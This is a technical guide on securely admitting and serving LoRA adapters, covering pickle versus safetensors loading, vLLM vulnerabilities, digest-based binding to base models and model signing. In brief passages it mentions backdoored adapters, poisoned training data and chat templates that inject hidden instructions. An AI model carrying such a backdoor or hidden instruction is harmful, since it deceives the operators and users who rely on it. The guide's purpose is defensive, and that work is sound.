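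The loader rejects a pickle file with a false extension early, when it reads the first eight bytes as the header length. In the "hello" example, those bytes are the letters "cbuiltin", which give a length of about 8 billion billion bytes, far above the limit of 100 million.

An operator can limit headers to 10 MB, a tenth of what the library allows. Each header entry takes up about 150 bytes, so an adapter that covers seven matrices in each of 32 layers, with an A and a B for each, has 448 entries and a header of about 67 KB. Adapters for models that divide their layers into experts can need much larger headers. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 18,432 expert matrices, according to jybsuper's *SGLang + LoRA Deep Dive*, and an adapter that covers them all would have a header of about 5.5 MB, which is still within the limit.

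The description requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the parser's check for this is switched off, with a note to add it in a later version. A file with a space before the brace should therefore pass this parser and fail a stricter one. This doesn't let anyone run code, but the intake program should enforce the rule itself, since otherwise it could accept a file that another tool rejects.

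The parser does not check the tensor values, which may include infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). Either would spoil every reply that uses the adapter. The parser also does not compare the tensor names with a list of expected layers. Both checks are easy to add at intake.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited the library in 2023 for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. It found no flaw that would let a file run code. It did find missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which different programs can read as different formats, and the developers fixed this. The audit is now three years old and did not cover other programs' parsers for the format, so the format's simplicity is a more lasting reason for confidence.

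### What serving software does with a .bin file

PEFT saves adapters as safetensors by default, but it also reads .bin files. Hugging Face describes the two formats as interchangeable, since both hold the same named matrices. An old adapter in .bin format will therefore load on its author's machine without any warning that a server should refuse it.

When vLLM has to fall back on a .bin or .pt file, its June 2026 code loads the file with torch.load and weights_only=True. This is safer than ordinary pickle loading, but the server's security then depends on the restricted loader.

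vLLM also does things in a different order for the two formats. With a safetensors file, it reads the header, compares the layer names with those it expects and only then reads the matrices. With a .bin file, it has to run the pickle first to find out what the layer names are. An adapter for the wrong architecture gets an error message either way, but a malicious .bin has had its chance by the time the message appears.

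The fallback creates another problem when a directory contains both formats. vLLM ignores the .bin file as long as the safetensors file is there. If someone deletes or renames the safetensors file, vLLM will load the .bin the next time it loads the adapter, and the .bin may contain different, untested weights. An approved directory should therefore never contain a .bin file.

Operators can also configure vLLM to use Tensorizer, a separate format for fast loading. vLLM then reads adapter_model.tensors from a separate directory and ignores the adapter's other weight files. An operator who checked only the safetensors file would have checked a file that the server doesn't use.

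vLLM's documentation makes the situation more confusing. The June 2026 copy of vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* shows adapter_model.bin in its example directory, lists it as a required file and tells users with a missing adapter to make sure that it exists. The code doesn't need it. Someone who follows the page literally might convert a good safetensors file back to pickle.

For SGLang, jybsuper traced the loading code as it stood in April 2026. The server reads the adapter's configuration, checks among other things that the rank is within its limit and that the adapter adds no new vocabulary, and then loads the matrices into main memory. None of these checks covers the file format, so operators can't assume that SGLang refuses .bin files.

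To check whether a particular engine version accepts pickle files, an operator can save a harmless adapter from PEFT with safetensors output switched off, put the .bin and its configuration file alone in a directory, and tell a test server to load it. If the adapter loads, something else has to block pickle files before they reach the engine. At least one engine, Modular's MAX, has an adapter loader that raises an error if the weights aren't in safetensors format.

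### Accepting an upload and converting an old one

Because engines differ, the operator's own intake program should enforce the rule before any engine opens the files. The program puts each upload in a quarantine directory that no server can read. If the adapter has a signature, the program checks it before parsing anything. It then accepts only files named adapter_config.json and adapter_model.safetensors. If it finds any other file, it rejects the upload, though it may simply discard a README.

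The program should also accept only ordinary files. A symbolic link points to another location, so one named adapter_model.safetensors could point to any file on the machine. A size limit is also useful, and the operator can calculate it from the configuration. An upload ten times larger than expected for its rank and layers contains something that needs an explanation, such as complete replacement layers.

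A file's name is not evidence of its format. SallySun's repository history shows that its author renamed the weight file from pytorch_model.bin. The intake program therefore has to open the weight file with a current safetensors parser and run the checks above. If an upload fails, the program should show the tenant a clear error and log the failure for the operator, since a pickle file with a .safetensors extension is more likely to be an attack than an accident.

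If a tenant has only a .bin file, the best solution is to ask the author to save the adapter again. PEFT writes safetensors by default, so this takes a few minutes, and the operator never has to open the pickle. When the author is out of reach, the operator can convert the file:

1. Start a disposable virtual machine or container with no network connection, no passwords or keys, and no access to other tenants' files. Give it the .bin to read, an empty directory to write to, and limits on memory and time. A virtual machine separates the process better, because containers share the host's operating system kernel.
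2. Load the file there with PyTorch 2.6.0 or later and an explicit weights_only=True. If the loader refuses, reject the adapter. Nobody should try again with weights_only=False.
3. Write the matrices to a safetensors file under the same names, with the same shapes and number types.
4. Read the new file back and compare it with the original, tensor by tensor. The names, types, shapes and bytes should all match.
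5. Delete the virtual machine or container and keep only the new file. Open it in a fresh process that has a safetensors parser and never calls torch.load, and run the normal intake checks.
6. Compute the SHA-256 digests of the new weight file and the configuration file, and enter them in the manifest.

The comparison in step 4 should use bytes because NaN doesn't equal itself, so comparing values would report a difference between two identical files that contain NaN. File size is also a rough check. SallySun's 16.8 MB adapter stores about 4.2 million four-byte numbers, and the converted file should be almost the same size. If it is half that size, the script has probably switched to a two-byte type, and the adapter is no longer quite the one its author tested.

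A successful comparison shows that the conversion lost nothing, provided the original file was not malicious. A malicious pickle that got past the restricted loader could take over the conversion process, write arbitrary weights and fake the comparison result. The isolation limits the damage because only one file leaves the machine, and the fresh process accepts it only if it is valid safetensors. The attacker has then submitted weights of their choice, which any tenant can already do by uploading a safetensors file.

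For the same reason, behavioural tests have to run on the converted file. Results for the .bin file don't automatically apply to it, and neither does the .bin file's signature, because the converted file has a different digest.

### What a pickle scanner adds

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them, lists the functions the file would import, and checks them against lists of known safe and dangerous functions. For SallySun's adapter, Hugging Face's scan shows the three imports that weights normally need. An additional import of os.system would be easy to spot.

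For an operator with a large collection of old adapters, a scan can show which directories still contain pickles, which files look suspicious enough to delete unopened, and which to convert first. The results can also help an investigator after an incident. But scanners can miss malicious files, so a clean result doesn't justify skipping the isolated conversion or loading a pickle on the server. An operator who accepts only safetensors has little use for a scanner once the old files are gone.

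### Configuration files and chat templates

A format check cannot detect harmful weights in a valid safetensors file, such as those of the leaking assistant in Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026).

The configuration file is JSON, so it can't contain code, but it can influence what code a program runs. Hugging Face's example for a LoRA adapter has an entry called auto_mapping, which names a Python module and a class within it. If a program imported whatever module the entry named, the author of the configuration could choose what to import, much as in a pickle, though only from modules already on the machine. The entry base_model_name_or_path has a similar weakness if a program downloads the model it names.

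The safest approach is a list of permitted fields and values. Hugging Face gives the adapter type and target layers as the minimum fields, and vLLM also needs the rank and alpha. The intake program can accept these and a few others, and reject any upload that sets another field to a non-default value.

Rejecting an adapter with unknown fields is better than deleting those fields. For example, use_rslora marks an adapter as rank-stabilised. If someone leaves it out when converting such an adapter of rank 16, the server applies the adapter at a quarter of its proper strength and reports no error. Hugging Face's guide to converting adapters tells readers that they should be fine leaving out a field such as use_rslora if they don't know what it does, which is true for many adapters but not for rank-stabilised ones.

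Chat templates need more caution because they are small programs. Most use Jinja, a language for filling in text, which supports conditions and loops. A template could add a hidden instruction to every conversation, or only to those in which the user mentions a certain word. This would have much the same effect as a backdoor, even if the weights were clean. Software that runs templates outside a restricted environment could also let them reach other parts of the program.

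vLLM doesn't read an adapter's template, so an operator who uses it can refuse templates in uploads and lose nothing. If an adapter really needs its own template, someone should review it as they would source code, and install it as part of the server's configuration.

### Model repositories that bring their own code

Base models also come from repositories, some of which contain Python files. Developers of a new kind of model often publish its code next to the weights because the standard libraries don't support it yet. Loading software usually has a setting called trust_remote_code, which allows it to download and run these files. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't remove this risk, because the same repository can contain a malicious Python file.

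Leaving trust_remote_code off is necessary but not always sufficient. According to *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), published in May 2026 by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, vLLM 0.14.1 hardcoded trust_remote_code=True for two model families, NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5. Loading one of these models from a malicious repository would run the repository's code even if the operator had explicitly set the option to False. INCIBE rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

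vLLM's developers had already tried to fix this kind of problem. INCIBE describes the flaw as left over from two earlier ones, CVE-2025-66448 and CVE-2026-22807, whose fixes had not covered these two files. The entry names no corrected version, so an operator who uses either family should look in the installed copies of nemotron_vl.py and kimi_k25.py and see what they pass for trust_remote_code.

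CVE-2026-41523 followed a month later and affects servers that run Python in optimised mode, which is turned on with the option -O or the setting PYTHONOPTIMIZE=1. A model's configuration can name its activation function, a simple formula that the model applies between its matrices. vLLM protected the step that loads this function with an assert, a Python statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Programmers normally use asserts to catch their own mistakes during development, and Python drops them all in optimised mode. According to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, an attacker could then publish a malicious model on Hugging Face and run code on a server that loaded it.

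Version 0.22.0 fixes the flaw. Servers running Python in its normal mode kept the assert and were not exposed, so there were probably far fewer vulnerable servers than old installations. NVD's entry also lists several Red Hat products that include vLLM. An operator who gets vLLM as part of another product has to check that product's updates, because the vLLM version number may not be visible.

Neither flaw is in the code that reads LoRA adapters, but both matter to anyone serving adapters because the base model runs in the same process, and code that takes over that process can read every tenant's prompts. An adapter can also lead an employee to download an unsafe base model, because its configuration specifies a base model and the employee may download it to try the adapter.

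The defence is the same as for adapters. The operator downloads the base model once, removes or reviews every Python file, and stores the result in a local directory. The server loads the model from that directory, without internet access. Internet access is blocked because a configuration file can refer to code in another repository, so loading a directory without Python files may still trigger a download. If the directory contains no code and the server can't download any, a mistake like the one in vLLM 0.14.1 causes an error at start-up instead of an intrusion.

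The server's own cache needs protection too. vLLM stores prepared files in cache directories so that it can start faster. vLLM's *Security* warns that the server loads these files without any cryptographic integrity check, and that some are in formats that can run code. Anyone who can write to the cache directories can therefore take over the server, even if every adapter and base model is stored as safetensors. The server's own account should own these directories, and neither the intake program nor the conversion process should have access to them.

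## Tying an adapter to the exact base model it was trained on

An adapter stored as safetensors cannot run code, but a server can still add it to the wrong base model. The resulting model may answer fluently but make more mistakes than it should, and the server reports no error. The usual safeguard is the base model's name in the adapter's configuration file, but anyone who can edit the file can change the name, and the weights stored under that name can also change. A reliable check compares digests of the base model's files instead.

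### The name in the configuration file

PEFT fills in the field base_model_name_or_path automatically when the function get_peft_model attaches a new adapter to a loaded model. The function copies the value from the model object, which stores the name or path used to load the model. If the adapter's author loaded the model from Hugging Face, the field contains a repository name such as meta-llama/Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If the author loaded it from a folder, the field contains that folder's path, which doesn't identify the model on another machine. The field can also be empty.

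When the configuration already names a different model, the function overwrites the old name, prints a warning and continues. It doesn't compare weights.

Changing the name later is just as easy. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Proper way of saving/loading models for complex workflows* gives three lines of Python that open a saved configuration, replace the base model's path and save the file. The user only wanted the adapter to point to a local copy of the base model, but the same code could also label an adapter with any other base model.

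Even if an adapter's configuration names the base model correctly, that name can lead to the wrong weights. The owner of a repository can upload new weights under the old name, and an administrator can replace the contents of a folder without renaming it.

### What the revision field records

The adapter's configuration has an optional field called revision, which selects a version of the named base model, not of the adapter. Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository, and a revision identifies one point in that history by branch, tag or commit ID.

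One of the tests in Hugging Face's PEFT library shows that a base model's name alone doesn't identify its weights. The test loads a tiny model twice under the same name, once at revision "v2.0.0" and once at "main", and attaches a new adapter to each. It passes only if the two models give different outputs. A new adapter has no effect, so the difference comes from the base weights. The test then saves the v2.0.0 adapter, reloads it with a function that also fetches the base model, and checks that the function fetched v2.0.0 again.

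This works only if the author supplies the revision twice, when loading the base model and again when attaching the adapter, because PEFT doesn't take it from the loaded model. If the author forgets the second step, the field stays empty, and anyone who reloads the adapter gets the base model from its main branch. Another of PEFT's tests uses a published adapter with an empty revision field, so operators should expect to encounter such adapters.

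An operator who needs to know what an adapter's author trained on should ask for a full commit ID as the revision, because it identifies fixed contents. A branch such as main moves with every upload, and the repository's owner can move a tag. Even a commit ID describes only the repository, and someone may have edited or damaged the files on the operator's disk. The server won't detect a mismatch in either the revision or the files, because the configuration reader in vLLM's *peft helper* discards the revision along with the base model's name.

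### What servers compare

vLLM can load an adapter in several ways, and only its built-in resolvers look at the base model's name. The relevant code in vLLM's *filesystem resolver* is a single condition. The adapter's type must be "LORA", and its base_model_name_or_path must be the same string as the model name with which the operator started the server. If the strings differ, the resolver returns nothing, and if no other resolver finds the adapter, the client gets a "not found" error.

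This comparison can reject good adapters. An operator might follow the safe practice of keeping a reviewed copy of the base model in a local directory and start the server with /srv/models/llama-3b. Every adapter whose configuration has the repository's name will then fail, even if the weights are identical. vLLM advises users with this problem to check that the configuration field matches the base model. The obvious fix is a script that writes the local path into every adapter's configuration, but then even adapters trained on a different base model will pass.

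The comparison also accepts an adapter trained on last year's weights if the base model's name hasn't changed. vLLM's *hf hub resolver*, which handles remote repositories, makes the same comparison after downloading the adapter. It doesn't specify a revision of the adapter, so those files may have changed too. The sample S3 resolver in vLLM's documentation never opens the adapter's configuration and uses the base model's name only to locate the adapter.

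Operators who list adapters at start-up can add a base_model_name to each. According to the documentation, this field's main purpose is to show the adapter's parent in the server's list of models. It isn't a reliable safeguard against a mismatch because, in the code of vLLM 0.22.0, the server ignores a name it doesn't recognise, raises no error and lists its own base model as the parent. An adapter declared for Llama 3.1 on a Llama 3.2 server would therefore be listed with Llama 3.2 as its parent.

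In NVIDIA's Dynamo, the DynamoModel configuration object has a baseModelName field, which must match the name the GPU servers were started with. Dynamo uses this field to find the servers that should load the adapter. This stops an operator from sending an adapter to servers with a differently named base model. But Dynamo is only comparing names, and the name comes from whoever writes the object, not from the adapter.

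| Way of loading | Use of the base model's name |
|---|---|
| vLLM, list at start-up | Optional, for display |
| vLLM, load request while running | The documented request has no such field |
| vLLM, built-in resolvers | Must equal the server's model name |
| Dynamo, DynamoModel | Must equal the server's model name; selects the servers |
| Dynamo, direct load request | The documented request has no such field |

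Hugging Face recommends that programmers who load adapters themselves load the base model with the same code used in training. This is sound advice, but a tenant who uploads an adapter to someone else's server can't follow it.

### Why a matching shape is not a matching model

Some mismatched adapters cause an error because their matrices have the wrong names or sizes. vLLM's *worker manager* reads the configuration, rejects an adapter whose rank is above the server's limit, and then reads the weights. For most layers, the loader in vLLM's *lora model* checks only the last part of the name, such as q_proj. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all have layers called q_proj, so this check doesn't reliably distinguish even between model families. It also ignores the layer's number, so a matrix for layer 35 passes on a model with 32 layers. The loader checks the vocabulary size only if the adapter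 changes the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers.

Differences in width may not cause an error either. In vLLM's *base linear*, the server prepares a block of zeros for each adapted layer and copies A and B into its top left corner. Judging by the code, the matrices of an adapter from a model of width 3072 would fit on a server whose model has width 4096, and the rest of the block would stay zero. A wider adapter should cause an error because it would not fit in the block. Some combined layers use other code, so an operator who wants to rely on an error should first try a narrow adapter on a test server.

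Checks of names or sizes cannot distinguish two base models with exactly the same architecture. For example, suppose the last layer of a filter gives each prompt a "safe" score and an "unsafe" score, and the filter picks the label with the higher score. The layer receives the prompt as a column of two numbers, x, and computes the scores as Wx, with "safe" first. An author trains a rank-1 adapter for the base matrix W, with a scaling factor of 1. The publisher later retrains the base model, which changes the layer's matrix from W to V.

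```
   W          B        A          B·A          V

 2  3        -1      1  0       -1  0        1  3
 1  0         1                  1  0        2  1
```

Take an attack, x = (1, 0), and a harmless prompt, x = (1, 1).

| Layer | Scores for the attack | Scores for the harmless prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, old base | 2, 1: safe | 5, 1: safe | 1 of 2 |
| W + B·A | 1, 2: unsafe | 4, 2: safe | 2 of 2 |
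| V, new base | 1, 2: unsafe | 4, 3: safe | 2 of 2 |
| V + B·A | 0, 3: unsafe | 3, 4: unsafe | 1 of 2 |

The adapter corrects a mistake in the old base model that the publisher had already fixed in the new one. Applying it to the new model makes the correction twice, and the server begins to block harmless prompts. All the matrices have the right shape, so the arithmetic runs normally. An operator who tested the new combination only with attacks would see a perfect result.

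In general, if V = W + D, the server computes W + B·A + D. The author tested W + B·A, but nobody has tested it with D added. If D is small, the adapter may work nearly as well as before, which is probably why many people move adapters between related models without noticing a problem. A real model has a different D in every layer, and each layer's altered output feeds into the next, so the effect is hard to predict from the weights and has to be measured. Running the adapter's test set on both base models, with and without the adapter, gives four scores like those in the last column of the table.

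Even on the right base model, an adapter for a mixture-of-experts model produces garbage, without an error, if the operator declares the wrong expert layout. The adapter either has a separate pair of matrices for each expert or stacks all the experts in one block. On servers in a mixed mode that supports both layouts, the operator declares the layout in the `is_3d_lora_weight` field of each load request.

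Nobody needs to enter this value by hand, because the intake program already reads the names in the safetensors header and can work out the layout from them, then save it in the adapter's registry record. According to vLLM's documentation, names in the separate layout contain an expert's number, as in experts.7.gate_proj, while stacked names look like experts.gate_up_proj. If the operator leaves the mixed mode off, vLLM ignores the field and takes the layout from the base model, and every adapter has to use that layout.

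### A digest for the base model

A base digest is a single SHA-256 value for everything in the base model that can affect its replies. This includes more than the weights. The same weights give different replies if the tokenizer splits text differently or the chat template adds an instruction. The digest should cover:

- every weight file, since publishers split large models into several, called shards, and the index that lists which shard holds each matrix;
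- config.json, which sets the architecture and constants used in the calculations;
- the tokenizer's files and the chat template;
- the file of default generation settings, if the server reads one.

The operator first computes each file's digest and writes a manifest with one line per file. The digests in this example are invented and shortened.

```
a41c...  chat_template.jinja
07be...  config.json
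5d92...  generation_config.json
c3f0...  model-00001-of-00002.safetensors
18aa...  model-00002-of-00002.safetensors
e67b...  model.safetensors.index.json
90d4...  tokenizer.json
2b15...  tokenizer_config.json
```

The base digest is the SHA-256 digest of the manifest. Two people with the same files get the same digest only if they write identical manifests, so the format needs fixed rules. Lines are sorted by file name, compared byte by byte, because directory listings and language settings can order names differently. Each line has the file's full digest in lower case, two spaces, the path relative to the model's directory, and a single newline character. File names may contain only plain letters, digits, dots, hyphens, underscores and slashes, because a name containing a newline could be read as an additional entry.

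A manifest of per-file hashes is safer than a single hash of all the files joined together. The single hash doesn't record where one file ends and the next begins, so someone could move bytes from the end of one file to the start of the next and get the same digest. A manifest also shows which file has changed.

The directory should contain only the files listed in the manifest. A program that checks those files but ignores any others could miss a second chat template that the server loads instead of the approved one. READMEs and licences can go in another directory, so that fixing a typo in a README doesn't change the model's identity.

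If the base digest includes the chat template, fixing one word in the template changes the digest, and no existing adapter matches any more. This is inconvenient but correct, because nobody has tested those adapters with the new wording. A second digest, covering only the lines for weight files, can reduce the retesting. If it is unchanged, the operator knows that only the text around the model differs and can choose a shorter set of tests.

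A matching base digest proves that two sets of files are identical, but models with different digests may still behave the same. If a publisher saves the same matrices in four shards instead of two, the digest changes but the calculations do not. The operator can compare the two copies matrix by matrix and, if every matrix matches, record the new copy as equivalent.

### Where the binding comes from

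A base binding is a record that ties an adapter's digest to the digest of its base model. The best time to compute the base model's digest is just before training, on the files that the training program is about to load. A company that trains its own adapters can have its training program compute this digest automatically.

If an adapter arrives with only the base model's name and commit ID, the operator can download that version of the base model and compute its digest. If there is no commit ID, the operator has to guess the version from the dates of the adapter and the base model's updates, then test the likely candidates. Asking the adapter's author is quicker if they can still be reached.

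The digest in a binding records the author's claim about which base model the adapter was trained on. Comparing it with the digest of the server's base model can show that the server uses the claimed model, but not that the author trained on it. A signature on the binding identifies who made the claim. The operator can also ask the author for a few test prompts and the next-token probabilities that the combined model assigned, then run the same prompts with the adapter on the claimed base model. Small differences are normal because GPUs round differently, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Large differences mean that the author used different weights, a different template or a different scaling factor.

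The binding belongs in the registry, outside the adapter's directory. The intake program accepts only two files in that directory, and a copy stored with the adapter would be as easy to edit as base_model_name_or_path.

### The architecture record

The operator also keeps an architecture record for each base model, built from its config.json and the headers of its weight files. The example values are for Llama 3.1 8B.

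| Entry | Example | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | LlamaForCausalLM | A base digest copied from the wrong model |
| Number of layers | 32 | Matrices for layers that don't exist |
| Target layers, with input and output widths | q_proj: 4096, 4096; k_proj: 4096, 1024 | A narrower adapter that would fit in a corner |
| Vocabulary size | 128,256 | An embedding from another tokenizer |
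| Expert layout | None | Matrices in the wrong places |
| Maximum rank | 16 | An adapter that the server will refuse |

The base digest already fixes all of these except the maximum rank, which is a server setting. The record is still useful because a person supplies the digest in a binding and may have copied the wrong one. The shapes come from the adapter itself, so if they don't fit the base model that the digest identifies, the digest is wrong.

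The default maximum rank in vLLM is 16, so a rank-32 adapter won't load until the operator raises the limit. vLLM's recommended value is the highest rank in use, because a larger one wastes memory. The --lora-target-modules setting limits adapters to certain kinds of layer to save time. An adapter that also covers other layers then won't run as its author tested it, so the server's list of layer types has to match the record.

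### Checks at admission and at load time

The admission gate is the set of checks run on an adapter before the registry accepts it. This part of the gate takes as input the adapter and the author's claim about its base model. "Precision" means the number format the server will use to run the base weights.

```
admit(adapter, claim):
    base = approved_bases[claim.base_digest]
    if no such base:                        refuse "unknown base"
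    if claim.model_class != base.model_class:

refuse "inconsistent claim"
    r = adapter.config.r
    if r > base.max_rank:                   refuse "rank too high"

    for each matrix in adapter.header:
        layer, side = split(matrix.name)
        if layer not in base.target_layers: refuse "no such layer"
        if side is A: expected = [r, layer.input_width]
        if side is B: expected = [layer.output_width, r]
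        if matrix.shape != expected:        refuse "wrong shape"
    if any layer lacks its A or its B:      refuse "incomplete pair"

    save binding(adapter digest, base digest, precision,
                 rank, layers, expert layout)
```

The shape rule applies only to ordinary layers. Embeddings and stacked experts arrange their weights differently and need separate rules. An operator who doesn't want to write those rules can refuse adapters that modify embeddings or stacked experts.

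At load time, the program compares the saved binding with the server that is about to use the adapter.

```
load(binding, server):
    if server.base_digest != binding.base_digest:

refuse "different base"
    if server.precision != binding.precision:

refuse "different precision"
    if digest(adapter files) != binding.adapter_digest:

refuse "adapter changed"
    if binding.rank > server.max_rank:      refuse "rank too high"
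    if server leaves out any binding.layers:

refuse "layer switched off"
    load adapter with binding.expert_layout
```

| Refusal | Reason |
|---|---|
| Unknown base | Nobody has approved or hashed these weights |
| Inconsistent claim | The author probably copied the wrong digest |
| Rank too high | The server has no room for the matrices |
| No such layer | The adapter comes from a deeper or different model |
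| Wrong shape | The server might fill only part of the layer, with no error |
| Incomplete pair | The product B·A needs both matrices |
| Different base | The combined model is one that nobody tested |
| Different precision | The running weights differ from those in the tests |
| Adapter changed | The approval was for other files |
| Layer switched off | Only part of the approved adapter would run |

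The value of server.base_digest has to come from the files the server loaded. If it comes from a line in a settings file, the program is comparing labels again. A start-up script can compute or verify the digest and write it to a place that only the operator's account can change.

An operator can put the load-time check in a custom vLLM resolver. vLLM passes the resolver only two strings, the server's model name and the adapter's name, so the resolver has to read the base digest from wherever the start-up script put it. It should be the only resolver on the server, because a built-in one could accept an adapter by name after the custom one had refused it. vLLM loads every available plugin unless VLLM_PLUGINS is set, so the operator should name the custom resolver there.

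After vLLM first loads an adapter successfully, it keeps the adapter's name and path. If it later removes the adapter from memory to make room, it rereads the files at that path on the next request for that adapter, without running the resolver. Someone who replaced the files in the meantime would get unapproved weights past the check. To prevent this, the operator can store each approved adapter in a directory named after its digest and give the server read-only access.

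### Quantised copies

Quantisation stores weights at lower precision to save memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes each and about 35 GB at four bits each, plus a little for scaling constants. Rounding changes almost every weight, so a quantised copy has a different base digest from the original.

If E is the rounding error from quantisation, the server computes W + E + B·A. This is the same situation as with the retrained model, but E usually does much less harm than a round of training. The adapter will often work nearly as well because its change is concentrated in a few directions, while the rounding errors are spread across all of them. vLLM supports several quantised formats and applies the adapter without checking whether the author trained it on those weights.

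Some authors train adapters directly on a quantised model to save memory. The correct base model for such an adapter is the quantised copy, so using the full-precision original counts as a substitution.

The registry should link each quantised copy to its source with a signed record. The record holds the digests of both base models, the program and version that did the conversion, its settings, and the digest of any sample text it used to choose the rounding. An investigator can use the record to repeat the conversion and compare the results. The record doesn't transfer any approvals, so an adapter approved for the original needs separate tests on the quantised copy and then a second binding to it.

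Some servers quantise the weights while loading them. The base digest still matches because the files on disk are the full-precision originals, but the model in memory is different. The binding therefore includes precision, and the entry should name the exact quantisation method, since two four-bit methods round differently.

### The cost of hashing

At an assumed 2 GB per second, hashing a 140 GB model takes 70 seconds. The real speed depends on the processor and, often more, on the disk. Eight processes hashing different shards in parallel would finish in about nine seconds if the disk could deliver 16 GB per second. A 35 MB adapter takes about 18 milliseconds, so the server can hash it every time it reads it from disk.

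The operator can compute the base model's digest once, when the model arrives, and save it in the registry under an account that the model server can't write to. Confirming later that the files haven't changed is harder. File sizes and modification dates are poor evidence because anyone who can replace a file can usually forge both.

The simplest solution is to hash the files again at each start. Across 100 servers, this takes almost two hours of machine time in total, but the servers work in parallel, so each starts only 70 seconds later. If that is too slow, the operator can put the files on a read-only disk image or use Linux's fs-verity feature, which stores digests for small blocks of a file and checks each block when a program reads it. This spreads the checking over the loading time. It also prevents someone from swapping a file after it has been hashed but before the server loads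 it, which the simple method allows.

### Verifying an adapter without seeing its weights

All these checks assume that the operator has the adapter's files. But a buyer may want to know whether an adapter works with a certain base model before paying for it, while the seller doesn't want to hand over the weights before being paid. For this case, *ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) proposes a method that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret numbers.

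The buyer has the base model and the seller has the adapter. They run the model together in a procedure that Roy and colleagues call Multi-Party Inference, and short proofs let the buyer check the adapter's part of the calculation. The buyer learns how the adapter performs on the intended base model without receiving the adapter's matrices, A and B.

Roy and colleagues report that validation takes one to two seconds per LoRA module. If a module is one adapted matrix, an adapter for seven matrices in each of 32 layers has 224 modules and takes about four to seven and a half minutes to validate one after another. The seller also has to produce the proofs, which in systems of this kind normally takes longer than checking them. Hashing the same adapter takes a fraction of a second.

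Roy and colleagues conclude that the delivered adapter works as claimed, but their method shows this only for the inputs the two parties tried. It would miss a backdoor whose trigger wasn't among them. Good results on a base model are also only indirect evidence that the seller trained the adapter on that model. The method is less useful on a shared server, where the operator needs the weights to serve the adapter and can examine them directly. It is more useful before a purchase, provided the buyer then confirms that the delivered files are the ones used to generate the proofs.

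*VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a different system with almost the same name, zkLoRA, which proves, without revealing the model's parameters or the training data, that each step of LoRA fine-tuning was done correctly. Such a proof could support the claim in a base binding if it also fixed the digest of the starting weights. It would not make the adapter safe, because an author can follow the training procedure correctly on poisoned data.

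## Signing adapters and admitting them through the same gate as base weights

Anyone can write the two digests of a base binding into a file. A signature adds the identity of whoever vouched for them. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), an open format for signing a whole directory of model files at once. It works on adapters as well as base models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format's parts. The software comes from Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that makes signing tools. Google (2025), together with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, announced the software's first stable version in April 2025.

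### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The signing program, model-signing, works in four steps:

1. It hashes every file in the directory, by default with SHA-256.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It writes the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check the signature into a single file, the bundle. The publisher stores this file beside the model, usually under the name model.sig.

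According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the program skips Git's own files and stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, unless the user allows links.

One signature over the manifest is safer than a signature on each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users can mix and match separately signed files. Someone could combine the weights of one adapter version with the configuration of another, and both signatures would be valid even though the scaling factor was wrong.

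To verify a model, the program first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the signed list. Verification fails if a file has changed or is missing, and normally also if it finds an extra file.

Sigstore's *model_signing* has no default signer, so the operator has to specify whose signature to expect. When an author signs with an ordinary key, the bundle contains the matching public key, and a verifier that trusted that key would accept a bundle from anyone. The operator therefore needs a record of the expected key or identity for each tenant, and must never take it from the upload.

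Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023), in its version of April 2024, lists these times:

| Model | Size | Signing | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| roberta-base-11 | 8 KB | 1 s | 0.6 s |
| YOLOP | 215 MB | 1 s | 1 s |
| bert-base-uncased | 3.3 GB | 1.6 s | 1.1 s |
| falcon-7b | 14 GB | 2.1 s | 1.8 s |

The measurements suggest that a 35 MB adapter takes up to a second to verify, but they are a year older than the first stable version, and the project doesn't name the machine it used. Hashing 8 KB takes almost no time, so starting the program and contacting Sigstore probably take up most of that second.

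### Long-lived keys, certificates and Sigstore identities

The simplest way to sign adapters is with a long-lived key. The adapter's author creates a key pair, gives the operator the public key and signs every adapter with the secret one. This works without an internet connection. But a thief who copies the secret key can sign adapters until someone notices, and there is no record of what the thief signed. Keeping the key in a hardware device makes it harder to copy, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) supports such devices through the PKCS #11 standard.

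A certificate authority issues a certificate to confirm that a public key belongs to a particular person or department until a given date. An operator who stores the authority's root certificate can accept new authors without exchanging keys with each one. However, the authority may have certified many other people, and the verify command that Maruseac and colleagues give takes a certificate chain but no expected name. An operator who uses this command should choose an authority that certifies only adapter authors, or check the name separately.

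Sigstore replaces the stored key with a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training program identifies itself with a token from a login provider, such as GitHub or Google, and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public, append-only log. The log records the time of signing, so a verifier can still accept the signature years after the certificate expires.

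An automated job can sign under its own identity. On GitHub Actions, a service that runs build and training jobs, this identity includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch. An operator can require a tenant's adapters to come from one reviewed training workflow on the main branch. An adapter that an employee signs from a laptop would fail that check.

Someone who steals an author's login can still sign as that author. The log records these false signatures, but authors need to monitor it to find them. The log also makes identities and signing times public. A tenant who objects to this can use a private Sigstore installation, which model-signing has supported since version 1.1.0.

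*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that includes Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, describes short-lived certificates as an emerging standard because long-lived keys can leak. Its example of a leak, the SolarWinds attack of 2020, doesn't really fit, because the intruders inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key. Short-lived certificates would not have helped. An intruder who gets into a tenant's training workflow could likewise tamper with an adapter before it is signed.

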